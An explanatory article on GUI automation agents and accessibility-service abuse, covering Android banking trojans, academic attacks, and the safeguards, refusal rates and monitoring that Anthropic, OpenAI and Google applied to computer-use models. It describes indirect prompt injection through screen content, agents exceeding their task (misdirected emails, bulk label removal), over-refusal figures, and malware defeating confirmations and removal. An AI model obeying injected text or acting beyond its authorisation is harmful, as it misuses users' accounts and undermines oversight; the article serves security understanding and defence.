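# Misuse of GUI Automation Agents: Unauthorised Control of Systems and Abuse of Accessibility Features

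## How a program reads and operates a screen

A GUI agent is a program that pursues a goal by reading a graphical user interface (the windows, buttons, menus and text fields on a screen) and operating it with clicks, taps and typing, as a person would. Many papers call it a "computer-use agent". In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions. People use these agents to order groceries, fill in forms and copy records between office systems that are not otherwise connected. The same ability lets an outsider operate someone else's phone or computer, and criminals were doing this before language models were involved. They used banking trojans, malware that poses as an ordinary app to steal bank credentials or move money, to operate phone screens through the accessibility features that Android provides for disabled users.

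### The loop

An agent observes the screen, chooses an action, carries it out and observes again, until it reaches the goal or gives up. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write one turn of this loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $m_t$ is what it has kept from earlier steps, and $a_t$ is the action it takes next. The policy, $\pi$, is in practice the language model together with its instructions. The tilde means that the policy samples an action from a range of likely ones, so the same screen can lead to different clicks. The observation includes whatever is on the screen, even text that strangers wrote, and the language model takes it in as much the same kind of input as the user's goal.

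The model chooses the actions and the developer's application carries them out, according to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models. The application sends the user's request to the model, which replies with one or more named actions, such as a left click at a certain position. The application performs them on the machine and returns the results, usually with a new screenshot. This repeats until the model answers in plain text or the application reaches its limit on turns. The application is ordinary software that can log an action, block it or ask a person to confirm it. Anthropic advises developers who want such confirmations to place them before every action, because the model can now return several actions at once and a batch may finish a multistep job within one turn.

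### Two ways of observing

A screenshot is the more general of the two, since it works for anything a display can show. The agent in *SCALECUA* (2026) receives only screenshots. Its model gives each click as a position on an imaginary grid of 1,000 by 1,000, and the surrounding software rescales that position to the real screen of 1,280 by 800 pixels. A picture has no structure, however, so the model has to recognise that a coloured rectangle is a button and then estimate where it lies.

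A program can also read the screen through the accessibility tree, the structured list of on-screen elements that an operating system gives to screen readers and other assistive software. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Android the tree holds each element's visible text, description, screen bounds and possible interactions, along with the state of the app. Agent developers like the tree because it is cheaper and more reliable than screenshots alone. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a tool that turns a web page's tree into short lines of text, such as a button with the label "Search" and a reference number. The model gives that number to click the button. Playwright, a tool for testing websites, uses nearly the same scheme.

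Bai and colleagues describe trees as often incomplete, noisy or inconsistent with what the screen displays. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of work across professional desktop programs, therefore gives every agent a screenshot and makes the tree optional. Remote-desktop windows and pages that draw their own graphics may have no useful entries in the tree, and in those cases Anthropic has the model fall back on screenshots and coordinates. A tree can also contain text that never appears on the screen, as Deivasigamani and colleagues point out, so a user who watches an agent work may see less than the agent reads.

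### Ways of acting

A program can simulate input by generating the same mouse, keyboard or touch events that a person would, so it can operate anything a person could. A simulated click or tap goes to whatever is at the chosen point on the screen at that moment.

A program can use accessibility actions without specifying screen coordinates. It picks an element from the accessibility tree and asks the operating system to press it, scroll it or fill it with text. Microsoft's *UI Automation*, which documents the Windows accessibility interface, describes this as manipulating the interface "by means other than standard input" and notes that automated test scripts use the same method as screen readers.

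Some agents operate a screen through developer tools made for software testing and debugging. The phone agent in *Imagine to Act* (2026) looks at screenshots but acts through the Android Debug Bridge, which lets a connected computer send commands to a phone. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents of several designs, supports that bridge, Linux desktop control and the browser-testing library Selenium, without treating their sets of actions as interchangeable. Some developer tools can do more than a mouse can. Anthropic's browser tool, for example, has functions that run scripts inside a page, upload files and read the page's network activity, which are off unless a developer enables them.

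A harmless example shows how observing and acting fit together. Suppose a messaging app displays a "Send" button on a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high. Its entry in the tree might look like this:

> Button, text "Send", clickable, enabled, bounds: left 840, top 1500, right 1040, bottom 1620

The numbers are pixel distances from the top left corner of the screen. To find a safe point to tap, the program calculates the middle of the rectangle, which is (840 + 1040) / 2 = 940 across and (1500 + 1620) / 2 = 1560 down. A simulated tap at (940, 1560) presses the button. With an accessibility action, the program doesn't need this calculation because it can press that entry through Android. An agent that has only a screenshot gets no bounds, so its model must estimate the button's position from the image, say 870 across and 650 down on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000. Rescaling gives 870 ×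 1.08 ≈ 940 and 650 × 2.4 = 1560, the same point as before.

The tap can still miss its target. Google's reference page for programmers, Android Developers' *AccessibilityService*, warns that an entry may be outdated because a window can change at any time. If the on-screen keyboard slides up before the tap, the point (940, 1560) may now belong to a letter key. A reference to the element itself usually still works after the layout shifts. Neither method confirms that a button marked "Send" sends anything, and a Microsoft study, *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), reports that agents do not check whether a button's function matches its label.

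### Why this control cuts across permissions

Phones and computers mostly grant permissions app by app. A torch app cannot read the contacts list without permission, and one app normally cannot open messages stored by another. A program that can press any button doesn't need those permissions, because the apps it operates already have them. It can open the mail app and read the user's mail. If the user is logged in to a shop with a saved card, it can buy things. Jones and colleagues write that an agent acting in a user's session has the user's full privileges, including payment and account access, and that the systems receiving its actions cannot reliably tell them from the user's own.

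A program normally gets data from another program through an application programming interface (API), a defined list of requests that the service's owner can allow or refuse individually. An agent that operates the screen does not need an API, which accounts for much of its commercial appeal. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* presents the ability to work in applications "that were never built for automation" as a main advantage, and quotes a customer whose agents work inside healthcare and insurance systems that have no API. Such systems are also unlikely to have settings that control what an automated agent may do.

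An Android accessibility service is an app that may read other apps' screens and act in them, to help people who cannot see or touch the screen in the usual way. According to Android Developers' *Create your own accessibility service (Views)*, these services have been able to select and activate elements on a user's behalf since 2011, and to scroll lists and work with text fields since 2012. They can also press Back, go to the home screen and open the notifications. A service receives events from all apps unless its developer limits it to named ones. The Android Developers reference also lists gestures, screenshots and overlays, which are windows that one app draws on top of another, sometimes invisibly. A screenshot fails if the window contains secure content. Only the user can start a service, by turning it on in the device's settings, but that one setting grants access that would otherwise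 take many separate permissions.

Disabled people need assistive software to have this much access. A blind person needs a phone that reads the banking app aloud as well as the others. Someone who cannot use their hands may rely on a program to press every button, including those in the settings and at the checkout. If the system barred assistive software from sensitive screens, its users would have to let a helper handle their money and read their private messages. Android Developers also mentions people who temporarily cannot fully use a device, such as drivers or parents looking after a small child.

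When a task needs administrator rights, Windows asks for the user's consent in a dialog that it shields from other programs, so that malware cannot simulate the click. But a person who depends on a screen reader has to hear and answer the same dialog, so Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* sets out an exemption. The developer must sign the program and declare the special access in its manifest (the file that describes it to Windows), and the program must sit in a protected location such as the Program Files folder. Microsoft tells developers not to use the exemption for anything other than assistive technology. Windows can use these conditions to check where a program came from and how it got onto the machine, but it cannot check what the program is for, because a click made for a disabled user is technically the same as one made for a thief.

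### Sandboxes and scope restrictions

Agent developers can limit this control in two basic ways. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, accounts and networks a program can reach. Anthropic describes a sandbox as a requirement for computer use. Its sample version runs a virtual display, a small Linux desktop and a few applications inside a container, isolated from the rest of the machine. A scope restriction limits the apps, data and actions an agent may use for a given task.

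Sandboxing and scope restrictions address different risks. An agent in a sandboxed browser cannot reach the files on its user's laptop, but if that browser is logged in to the user's bank, the agent can still make a payment. A scope restriction could let it read the balance but not transfer money. For tasks that require a login, Anthropic recommends a separate account with few privileges, and human confirmation of any change to the account. Scope can be hard to define in advance. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out office and technical work, treats permissions as part of the definition of a task, but it also describes open-ended jobs in which the agent has to find out as it works what it is authorised to access.

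### Four cases of unauthorised control

Before releasing Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser, OpenAI sorted its risks by who was at fault: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, or a hostile website (*Operator System Card*, 2025). Malware adds a fourth case, in which the device's owner has not asked for an agent. In each case somebody lacks authorisation in the everyday sense, meaning permission from the person whose device, account or data is at stake. The legal meaning of authorisation is disputed, especially when a website's owner objects to an agent that the agent's user has approved.

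A user may direct an agent to do harm, such as impersonating or defrauding someone. The agent follows its user's instructions, on a machine the user may well own. But the user lacks authorisation, because the people whose identity, money or accounts the agent uses have not consented.

Malware may contain an agent or call one over the network. WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, describes PromptSpy, Android malware that uses Google's Gemini model to interpret what is on the screen. The malware's operator has no authorisation from the phone's owner, even if the owner turned on the accessibility service, because the owner agreed to a false description of the app.

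A third party may deceive an honest user's agent, usually through indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in what the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Deivasigamani and colleagues tested such text in notifications, calendar entries and the notes field of a contact, all of which an agent might read during an innocent task. The user has authorised the agent's access, but whoever wrote the text has no right to use it. Security engineers have an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that is tricked into using its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

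Finally, an agent may exceed its task without being prompted to. In OpenAI's tests of Operator without safeguards, the agent sent an email to the wrong recipient and, in two instances, wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk. The user had given it access to a mailbox for a task, but had not authorised these actions.

Only the harmful user and the malware operator commit misuse in the strict sense, which is harm that the person directing the agent intends. The distinction matters because the four cases need different remedies, even though a tap at (940, 1560) looks the same in all of them. A confirmation request before "Send" lets an honest user catch a wrong address, and perhaps a message that resulted from a stranger's text. A user who intends harm will confirm the action, and malware that can press any button may be able to press the confirmation button too.

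## Malware that used accessibility services before language models

*A11y Attacks* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2014) showed that a program can press the confirmation buttons meant for the user. The paper was the first security evaluation of accessibility ("a11y") support in Windows, Ubuntu Linux, iOS and Android. It presented twelve attacks, eleven of them new, that got past defences such as the Windows consent dialog and the barriers between phone apps.

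Jang and colleagues argued that the assistive program, the operating system and the app receiving the input would each have to check that the input really comes from the user, because none of them has enough information to verify this alone. For example, the operating system cannot simply block a voice-control program, so the program itself must check that the voice is its user's. The researchers found checks missing or faulty at all three levels and believed that a real solution would need a new architecture.

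### Warnings about Android

In *On Malware Leveraging the Android Accessibility Framework*, Kraunelis, Chen and colleagues (2014) built a test app that used the accessibility service to detect when the user opened another app, and could then show a fake login page in place of the real one. It detected the launch of all six apps they tried, including Facebook and Bank of America. Four antivirus apps found nothing suspicious in the test app.

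A watchful user might still have caught malware of this kind. Accessibility access alone lets a program press buttons, but the user sees the screens change. An overlay can hide the real screen, but a program that can only draw overlays has trouble finding out how the user responds. *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) combined the two permissions in a test app that could read the screen, change what the user saw and operate the phone behind the overlay. In one test, the app installed a second app with every permission turned on while the participant watched a 20-second animation. In another, it stole the password to a Facebook test account.

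None of the 20 participants suspected an attack, although each also used the phone without one for comparison. Two noticed glitches in the login test, caused by bugs in the prototype, but did not realise what had happened. Even after the researchers told the participants that the app was malicious and let them examine the phone, nobody could work out what it had done. Only five knew what an accessibility service was. The sample was small and came from a single research institution.

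Android automatically granted the overlay permission to apps from the Play Store, and the test app used overlays to trick people into turning on its accessibility service. Google approved an app within a few hours even though it requested both permissions and contained an undisguised function for downloading and running arbitrary code.

Google acknowledged the problems, but most of them came from the design of Android and had no simple patch. *How Android's UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility* (Kalysch, Bove and Müller, 2018) describes a similar response to seven bug reports sent to Google between December 2017 and March 2018. Google marked three as "won't fix" and gave the other four a low severity rating or none. Individual apps offered little protection. According to *Accessileaks*, merely enabling an accessibility service left 72% of the top finance apps and 80% of the top social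 media apps open to eavesdropping.

Google could not easily reserve these services for disabled people either. Fratantonio and colleagues found 24 apps with an accessibility service among 4,455 top apps in the Play Store, none of them purely for people with disabilities. Most were security products such as password managers. When Google told developers in 2017 to justify such uses or risk having their apps removed from the store, they protested and Google relented, according to Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026).

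### Cerberus

By June 2019 criminals were renting out banking trojans to one another. That month the mobile security company ThreatFabric found a new one, Cerberus, on underground forums. Its renters could commit fraud without writing malware or maintaining the servers behind it. According to ThreatFabric's *Cerberus* (2019), the developers advertised on Twitter, where they also made fun of antivirus companies.

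Samples of Cerberus posed as Flash Player and asked the user to turn on an accessibility service. The trojan then granted itself further permissions without further help from the user, such as those for sending text messages and making calls. It switched off Play Protect, Google's built-in malware scanner, and resisted removal. It also used the accessibility service to detect which app was open, so it could cover a bank's login page with a fake one. ThreatFabric listed 30 target apps, half of them from French, American and Japanese banks and the rest mostly for mail, messaging and social media.

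A stolen password is often not enough to log in, because many services also ask for a one-time code. Some users get these codes from an authenticator app on the same phone, and malware with accessibility access can read them off the screen. In February 2020, ThreatFabric's *2020* (2020) attributed this ability to a new version of Cerberus. That September, ThreatFabric's *Alien* (2020) corrected this and identified the samples as Alien, a separate trojan that grew out of Cerberus's code. Cerberus itself gained the feature in May 2020, with almost identical code.

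Alien could also read every notification on the phone. As a precaution, Android makes the user grant that permission by hand in the settings, but Alien operated the settings itself. People who rented Alien could control the phone remotely through TeamViewer, a legitimate support tool. Alien used the accessibility service to log in to TeamViewer and set it up.

Cerberus lasted about a year on the rental market. Its developers failed to fix technical problems, and Play Protect eventually detected every sample on infected phones. Customers complained, and in August 2020 the owner refunded them and gave the source code to a forum administrator. The code soon became public, though Play Protect immediately caught the first samples that other criminals built from it.

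### Payments without an operator

Criminals wanted to control the victim's own phone because banks had become better at recognising unfamiliar devices. Logging in from another device with a stolen password might trigger an alarm, but a payment from the customer's usual phone looked normal. ThreatFabric traces this approach on Android back to 2016, when the group behind the Retefe trojan used TeamViewer to take over phones.

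Remote control takes up a criminal's time, however. According to the security company NCC Group, trojans such as Anatsa and Oscorp needed a live operator to enter and authorise each transfer. An automated transfer system instead uses a script to fill in the fields of the real banking app and start the payment through the accessibility service, so one group can steal from many victims at once.

Gustuff, an early example, could target more than 100 banking apps, according to research by the security company Group-IB reported in Bisson (2019). ThreatFabric's *The Rage of Android Banking Trojans* describes the script Gustuff used against the app of St.George, an Australian bank. The script logged in for the victim and paid a money mule, someone who receives stolen funds for the thieves. The method was still "fairly new on Android" when SharkBot appeared in October 2021, according to Cleafy's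 *SharkBot*.

These scripts took a lot of work to write because each one had to fit a particular app. The writer needed to know which screens led to a payment, what each field meant and which warnings might appear on the way. Supporting different phones added to the work. The "Send" button in the earlier example is at (940, 1560) on a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels. On a screen of 720 by 1,600, the same layout would put it at about (627, 1040), and a script that still tapped 940 pixels across would tap outside the screen. A script can look for the button's label in the accessibility tree instead, but the label may change with the phone's language or an app update.

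Criminals tried to reuse this work against more targets. In 2023 Security Affairs reported on a new version of the trojan Xenomorph, which had a general engine for automated transfers and could target more than 400 banks and other financial institutions. With such an engine, developers don't have to write a new program for every bank, though someone still has to work out how each app behaves. PromptSpy, the 2026 malware that uses a language model to interpret the screen, can skip some of that preparation.

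### What the malware targeted

Malware analysts had trouble identifying which apps a trojan targeted, because many trojans scramble the names of their targets and download the attack code only after finding a targeted app on the phone. *DVa* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presented a system that makes an infected phone appear to have any of 37,000 popular apps installed and imitates the signals those apps would send on opening. If the malware reacts, revealing a target, the system traces its code to work out what it would do to that app. In a test on 20 samples from ten malware families, DVa found 206 of 220 known targets.

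The researchers then ran DVa on 9,850 samples from August to December 2022. All of them requested accessibility access, and at least five antivirus engines had flagged each one. DVa found that 4,291 of the samples targeted a total of 215 apps. Banking accounted for 159 of these, followed by cryptocurrency (16), shopping (13), social media (11), transport (6), authentication (5) and communication (5). The true number of targets is probably higher, because another 4,614 samples depended on servers that no longer responded.

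Xu and colleagues distinguish seven types of abuse. One is the ransom screen, which locks the owner out of the phone and demands money. The other six all affected banking apps:

| Type of abuse | Banking apps affected | Malware samples |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing login details | 147 | 3,296 |
| Stealing authentication codes | 122 | 2,444 |
| Dialling network service codes | 103 | 2,067 |
| Hiding or deleting notifications | 98 | 1,930 |
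| Making automatic payments | 35 | 755 |
| Faking phone calls | 5 | 340 |

Far fewer samples made payments than stole login details, as one would expect if payment scripts were hard to write, although banks' security checks may also have deterred criminals. The code is better evidence of the work involved. For banking apps, an average routine contained 29 calls that inspected the screen and only 2.4 that acted on it. Pressing a button was easy, and most of the code was for recognising where the malware was in the app. DVa also found automatic payment routines in a Cerberus sample, aimed at twelve apps that earlier reports on the trojan had missed. ThreatFabric had found no such feature in the 2019 version.

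Almost all the malware defended itself. DVa opened various settings pages on the infected phones and monitored the malware's response. In 92% of the samples, the malware prevented the user from withdrawing its accessibility permission, usually by leaving the page at once. The same share blocked attempts to look up or uninstall the malware, and 89% disabled the phone's protection. Only 19% stopped the user from switching off the phone, perhaps because doing so would have made the infection obvious.

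Apps can hide their most sensitive contents from untrusted accessibility services, but when Xu and colleagues tested eleven leading authenticator apps on Android 14, only two hid their codes. The other nine were open to the kind of theft that Alien had introduced four years earlier.

### A proposal to constrain accessibility services

An app that hides its contents from every accessibility service also hides them from screen readers. In 2021 Huang, Backes and Bugiel, in *A11y and Privacy don't have to be mutually exclusive*, looked for a way to restrict malware without shutting out disabled users. They first compared 95 apps that include accessibility services: 55 malicious ones, 35 utilities such as password managers, and 5 assistive apps.

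The access an app requested and the functions it used did not distinguish malware from assistive apps. Both malware that silently installs apps and programs for controlling a phone by voice read the screen and press buttons. Assistive apps often need broader access than malware does. The two groups differed in what triggered an action and where the information went. A screen reader turns text into speech, while spyware sends it over the internet. A voice-control program clicks when its user speaks, while malware may start clicking as soon as it has permission.

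Huang and colleagues divided an accessibility app into up to three modules, each in its own sandbox. One detects the user's intention, for example from the camera, another reads or operates the screen, and a third produces output such as speech. Android controls what passes between them. The rest of the app gets only a reference to any private text, so it can pass the text along but not read it. In a screen reader built this way, the module that receives the text can send it to the loudspeaker but has no access to the network.

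The researchers rebuilt two apps to fit the design. TalkBack, Google's screen reader, took 7.8 milliseconds longer to respond, and EVA Facial Mouse, which lets people move a pointer with their head, took 13.9 milliseconds longer. Users would not notice either delay. But developers would have to rewrite their apps. For TalkBack, this meant changing more than 3,000 of roughly 27,000 lines of code. They conceded that a malicious app could still click "blindly", at fixed positions without seeing the screen. Android could prevent this only if it had a trustworthy module to confirm what the user wanted.

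Malware already used this loophole. Xu and colleagues recreated the defence on Android 13 and tested it on 14 malware samples, which had shown 42 harmful behaviours on Android 9. Four samples were incompatible with Android 13 and never ran. The other ten showed 28 harmful behaviours on Android 13 without the defence and 17 with it, so 61% got through. The 17 are 40% of the original 42, but that figure overstates the defence's effect because the 42 include behaviours from the samples that never ran. The defence stopped all five cases of screen recording but only three of nine cases in which malware moved through the phone's screens, because much of that malware tapped at fixed coordinates.

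### Scale in 2025 and 2026

Security vendors counted 30 targeted apps for Cerberus in 2019, at least 226 for Alien in 2020, and more than 400 targeted institutions for Xenomorph in 2023. These counts don't measure victims, and a long list of targets may consist largely of fake login pages, which are much easier to add than working payment scripts. Xu and colleagues' figure of 9,850 is a count of malware files, many of them variants of the same few families, and doesn't show how many phones they infected.

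Malwarebytes, which sells protection against such malware, reported in March 2026 that more malware frameworks were abusing accessibility services. It had come across two in December 2025: DroidLock, which steals personal data before demanding a ransom, and Albiriox, which gives attackers remote control of the phone. In February 2026 one of its researchers found another behind a fake Google security page.

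ThaiCERT's *"RatOn" Android Malware Uses NFC Relay and ATS Techniques* (2025) describes a trojan that still used automated transfers, but also used overlays and relayed contactless payment signals. Its targets included the Czech banking app George Česko and cryptocurrency wallets such as MetaMask and Phantom.

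## The first GUI agents and the conditions of their release, from October 2024

Banking trojans that made payments on their own needed a script written for each app. In October 2024 Anthropic offered developers an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a program without such a script by looking at a screenshot and choosing where to click. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in desktop and web programs, it completed only 14.9% of the tasks, or 22% when allowed 50 steps instead of 15, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*. People complete about 72%.

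OpenAI and Google followed within a year. All three companies kept their models on their own servers and set conditions for using them. Other developers published GUI agents for anyone to download, which makes such conditions much harder to enforce.

### Anthropic's public beta

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains why the company released such an error-prone ability. It argues that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has. Given the strength of its model at the time, Anthropic was mostly worried about present-day harms. A later model might be able to contribute to a catastrophe, and if that model were also the first to operate computers, the company would face both problems at once. It preferred to start "before the stakes are too high". The argument works only if what the company learns from the early release still applies to much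 stronger models.

Anthropic's testers identified four ways to abuse the new ability: creating accounts in bulk, distributing content in bulk, getting past age checks and filling in forms abusively. They considered none of these imminent. All four take less human work when nobody has to operate the computer, so the risk depended largely on how reliable the model became.

Anthropic built new classifiers to detect abuse. These are programs that sort a model's activity into categories such as permitted and suspicious. With a US election coming up, the company also monitored requests for election-related activity. It had systems for "nudging" Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites, a weaker measure than blocking those activities.

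Anthropic published refusal rates for ordinary conversation but not for computer use. The upgraded model refused 89.2% of toxic prompts in a test based on real chatbot conversations, down from 96.4% for its predecessor. It also wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless prompts, down from 11.0%. These figures are weak evidence about computer use, because a model that refuses to write something harmful may still carry out a harmful task through a series of clicks.

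### OpenAI's Operator

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a research preview. Keegan reported in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer* that only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States could use it at first. Operator worked in a remote browser that OpenAI provided, whereas Claude operated machines that Anthropic's customers set up themselves. This gave OpenAI more control, including the ability to keep the agent off certain websites and pause it in the middle of a task.

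OpenAI decided what Operator could do by considering how much harm a task or action could cause and how easily someone could undo it. Operator could search for a pair of shoes without asking, because searching is harmless, but it had to ask before buying them, because that costs money. OpenAI barred it from buying or selling stocks and trained it to refuse banking transactions. Users also had to follow rules against, among other things, impersonating people without their consent and misleading others about the extent to which they were dealing with an agent.

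In OpenAI's internal tests, Operator refused 97% of harmful tasks that involved taking action, such as buying illicit items, and 94% of high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. But it passed OpenAI's standard test for needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model from which OpenAI had developed it.

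OpenAI warned that a good score on its tests would not guarantee the same performance in real use. It had recruited outside testers in twenty countries to look for ways around the safeguards, but advised them to avoid tasks that could do real harm. Some built mock websites, databases or emails instead. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers' findings might not capture the worst risks.

On email services and other sensitive sites, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI called this "watch mode" and meant it mainly to catch the agent's mistakes. A fraudster can also stay and watch, but the time this takes makes it harder to run many frauds at once. Criminals using the Anatsa trojan similarly had to spend time authorising each transfer.

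OpenAI planned to monitor for abuse after the release, using automated systems and human reviewers, and to act against users who broke its rules. Such monitoring can catch misuse that refusals miss. A request to register an account on a website is usually innocent, so a model given only that request has little reason to refuse it, but the company has good reason to step in when one customer makes the same request several hundred times.

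In March 2025 OpenAI made the model available to selected developers through its API, which let them use it outside OpenAI's browser. The model now completed 38.1% of OSWorld tasks, and OpenAI still did not consider it reliable on a full desktop. Developers could also change the model's standing instructions. OpenAI expected this to increase the potential for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and expected that the API could allow more spam or fraud. OpenAI expanded its monitoring to look for jailbreaks and suspicious patterns of use, and gave developers a ready-made isolated environment.

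Two months later OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a stronger model, o3, but left the API on the older one. Safeguards for the new version included rate limits, which cap how much a user can do in a given time, even when each request looks innocent. OpenAI said the limits were meant to deter or prevent "scaled abuse".

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code, and access to services such as Google Drive. It expected this new product, ChatGPT agent, to reach more people than the Operator preview had. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares it with both versions of Operator on some of the same tests:

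| What the agent did | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted attempts to make it fetch and leak private data | 58% | 75% | 67% |

The new agent was better at ignoring stray instructions but worse than its immediate predecessor at refusing tasks such as transferring money between accounts, failing to refuse 11% of them, up from 2%. In OpenAI's tests, it always asked for confirmation before completing a financial transaction, but a thief using a stolen account would confirm the payment.

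On OpenAI's own test sets, ChatGPT agent refused 98.5% of privacy-invading tasks and 97% of forbidden financial activities such as gambling. OpenAI's human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, concentrated on biological risk and prompt injection. Nobody reported a comparable exercise on fraud or bulk abuse through the browser. OpenAI again planned automated and human review of users' activity, but its discussion of harmful users includes no findings from the six months Operator had been available.

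### Google's computer-use model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in October 2025. Developers could get it through the Google AI Studio and Vertex AI platforms, and Browserbase hosted a demonstration, according to The Decoder. Google built it mainly for web browsers. It showed promise on phones but did not yet support control of a whole desktop.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) puts "intentional adversarial misuse" first in its list of risks, but the example it gives is a website with malicious instructions embedded in it, which is prompt injection rather than misuse by the user. Google's announcement, *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, is clearer and lists intentional misuse by users separately from prompt injection.

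A separate safety service assessed each action the model proposed before the developer's software carried it out. It could block actions that Google's policies prohibited, or require confirmation for purchases, messages, changes to files, and access to health or financial records. Google also blocked websites known for illegal or dangerous content. Developers could add their own restrictions, for instance on controlling medical devices or getting past CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs.

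Google depended on developers to make the confirmations work. Their software carries out the clicks and runs on their own machines, so Google cannot easily tell whether a person approved a click. Its terms therefore prohibited developers from bypassing a required confirmation, which gives Google grounds to act against any developer it catches doing so.

Google published scores for how well the model completed web and phone tasks, but no refusal rate for harmful ones. It relied on earlier safety tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the new model was built on. It also left the new model out of its assessment of severe risks, on the grounds that the model could only control browser and phone interfaces. By contrast, OpenAI had reasoned that control of a computer might plausibly help with biological work or with a model's ability to copy itself, so it adapted its tests for both to Operator and reported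 low risk.

### Changes by late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published a kind of figure that its first release had lacked. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports a test of 112 malicious computer-use tasks in a sandbox. The tasks covered surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse. The model could use both a graphical interface and typed commands.

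Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of the tasks, the same share as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 refused 84.68% and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. Mythos 5.1 therefore did not refuse the equivalent of 16 of the 112 tasks, though it may have tried some of them and failed. Anthropic tested the models alone, without the extra safeguards it applies to its products.

The results for malicious coding requests were nearly the reverse. Opus 5 refused the fewest, 83.6%, while the other three models refused between 90.3% and 90.7%. The two tests used different requests, so comparing their rates cannot establish whether GUI use is more or less dangerous than coding. However, the results do show that a model's refusal rate in one kind of work does not reliably predict its rate in another.

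Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Accepting such claims is a particular problem for a GUI agent, because the screen looks the same whether the person asking it to read a mailbox owns it, manages it for an employer, or stole the password.

In 2024, Anthropic considered bulk distribution of content a future risk. Two years later it tested whether a model could run a deceptive social media campaign lasting several weeks, with simulated users and obstacles such as account bans. It used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which had less training to avoid harm. The model's median scores were 29.5 out of 32 for a campaign to discourage voting and 28.5 for one to inflame social divisions. The fully trained models refused to take part.

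Those scores are close to the test's maximum, but Anthropic classified the danger as inconclusive because persuading simulated users is different from persuading people. The model also had tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results, so the test measures campaign planning more than screen operation. Still, Anthropic had written in 2024 that computer use could not operate at a scale that would add to existing election risks, and it would be hard to say the same of a model that can keep a campaign running through account bans.

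Agents have become harder to hijack, though graphical interfaces remain a weak point. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injections that had worked in public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time overall, 4.1% when the agent was operating a graphical interface, and 0.3% when it was coding.

Screen control has gone from a separate experiment to a routine feature. Google's developer documentation, *Computer use*, describes support for browsers, phones and desktops in the Gemini 3.x and Gemini 4 models, with safety policies that developers can configure. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Mowshowitz saw "some small additional risk" from the OpenAI model's improved ability to act on its own, including its computer use, though this was an outsider's judgement and not a test result.

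Developers still stage access, but they now divide it differently. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another model in two versions. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the versions differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields. A customer who wants an agent to fill in forms or open accounts does not need the restricted version. The main barriers to bulk abuse of that kind are refusals and account monitoring.

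### Hosted and open release

When a company hosts the model, it receives every screenshot before the agent acts on it. The company can refuse a request, delay an action or close the customer's account, and it can improve its safeguards for everyone at once. While OpenAI was preparing Operator, testers discovered new prompt injection attacks. OpenAI updated its monitor, and within a day the share of prompt injections it caught rose from 79% to 99%.

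In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the code that operates the screen, or both. Anyone with a copy can run the agent without the developer's knowledge, and the developer cannot take the copies back. In January 2025, the month Operator came out, ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok) released UI-TARS, which works from screenshots. In December 2025 another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, released Open-AutoGLM, which operates Android phones. Both companies published their code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it for any purpose.

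ByteDance and Zhipu also published warnings. ByteDance acknowledged that UI-TARS-1.5, released in April 2025, could get past CAPTCHAs and that people might misuse it for unauthorised access. It said internal safety evaluations were under way. Zhipu said Open-AutoGLM was for research and learning only, and prohibited using it to obtain information illegally or interfere with systems. These terms are stricter than the code's licence, which allows commercial use.

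Open-AutoGLM has safeguards much like Operator's. It can ask for confirmation before a sensitive action and hand control to the user for logins and verification codes. These safeguards benefit an honest user as much as Operator's do, but a dishonest user can remove them because they are part of code that the user runs and can edit. If the model also runs on that user's own computer, Zhipu won't find out.

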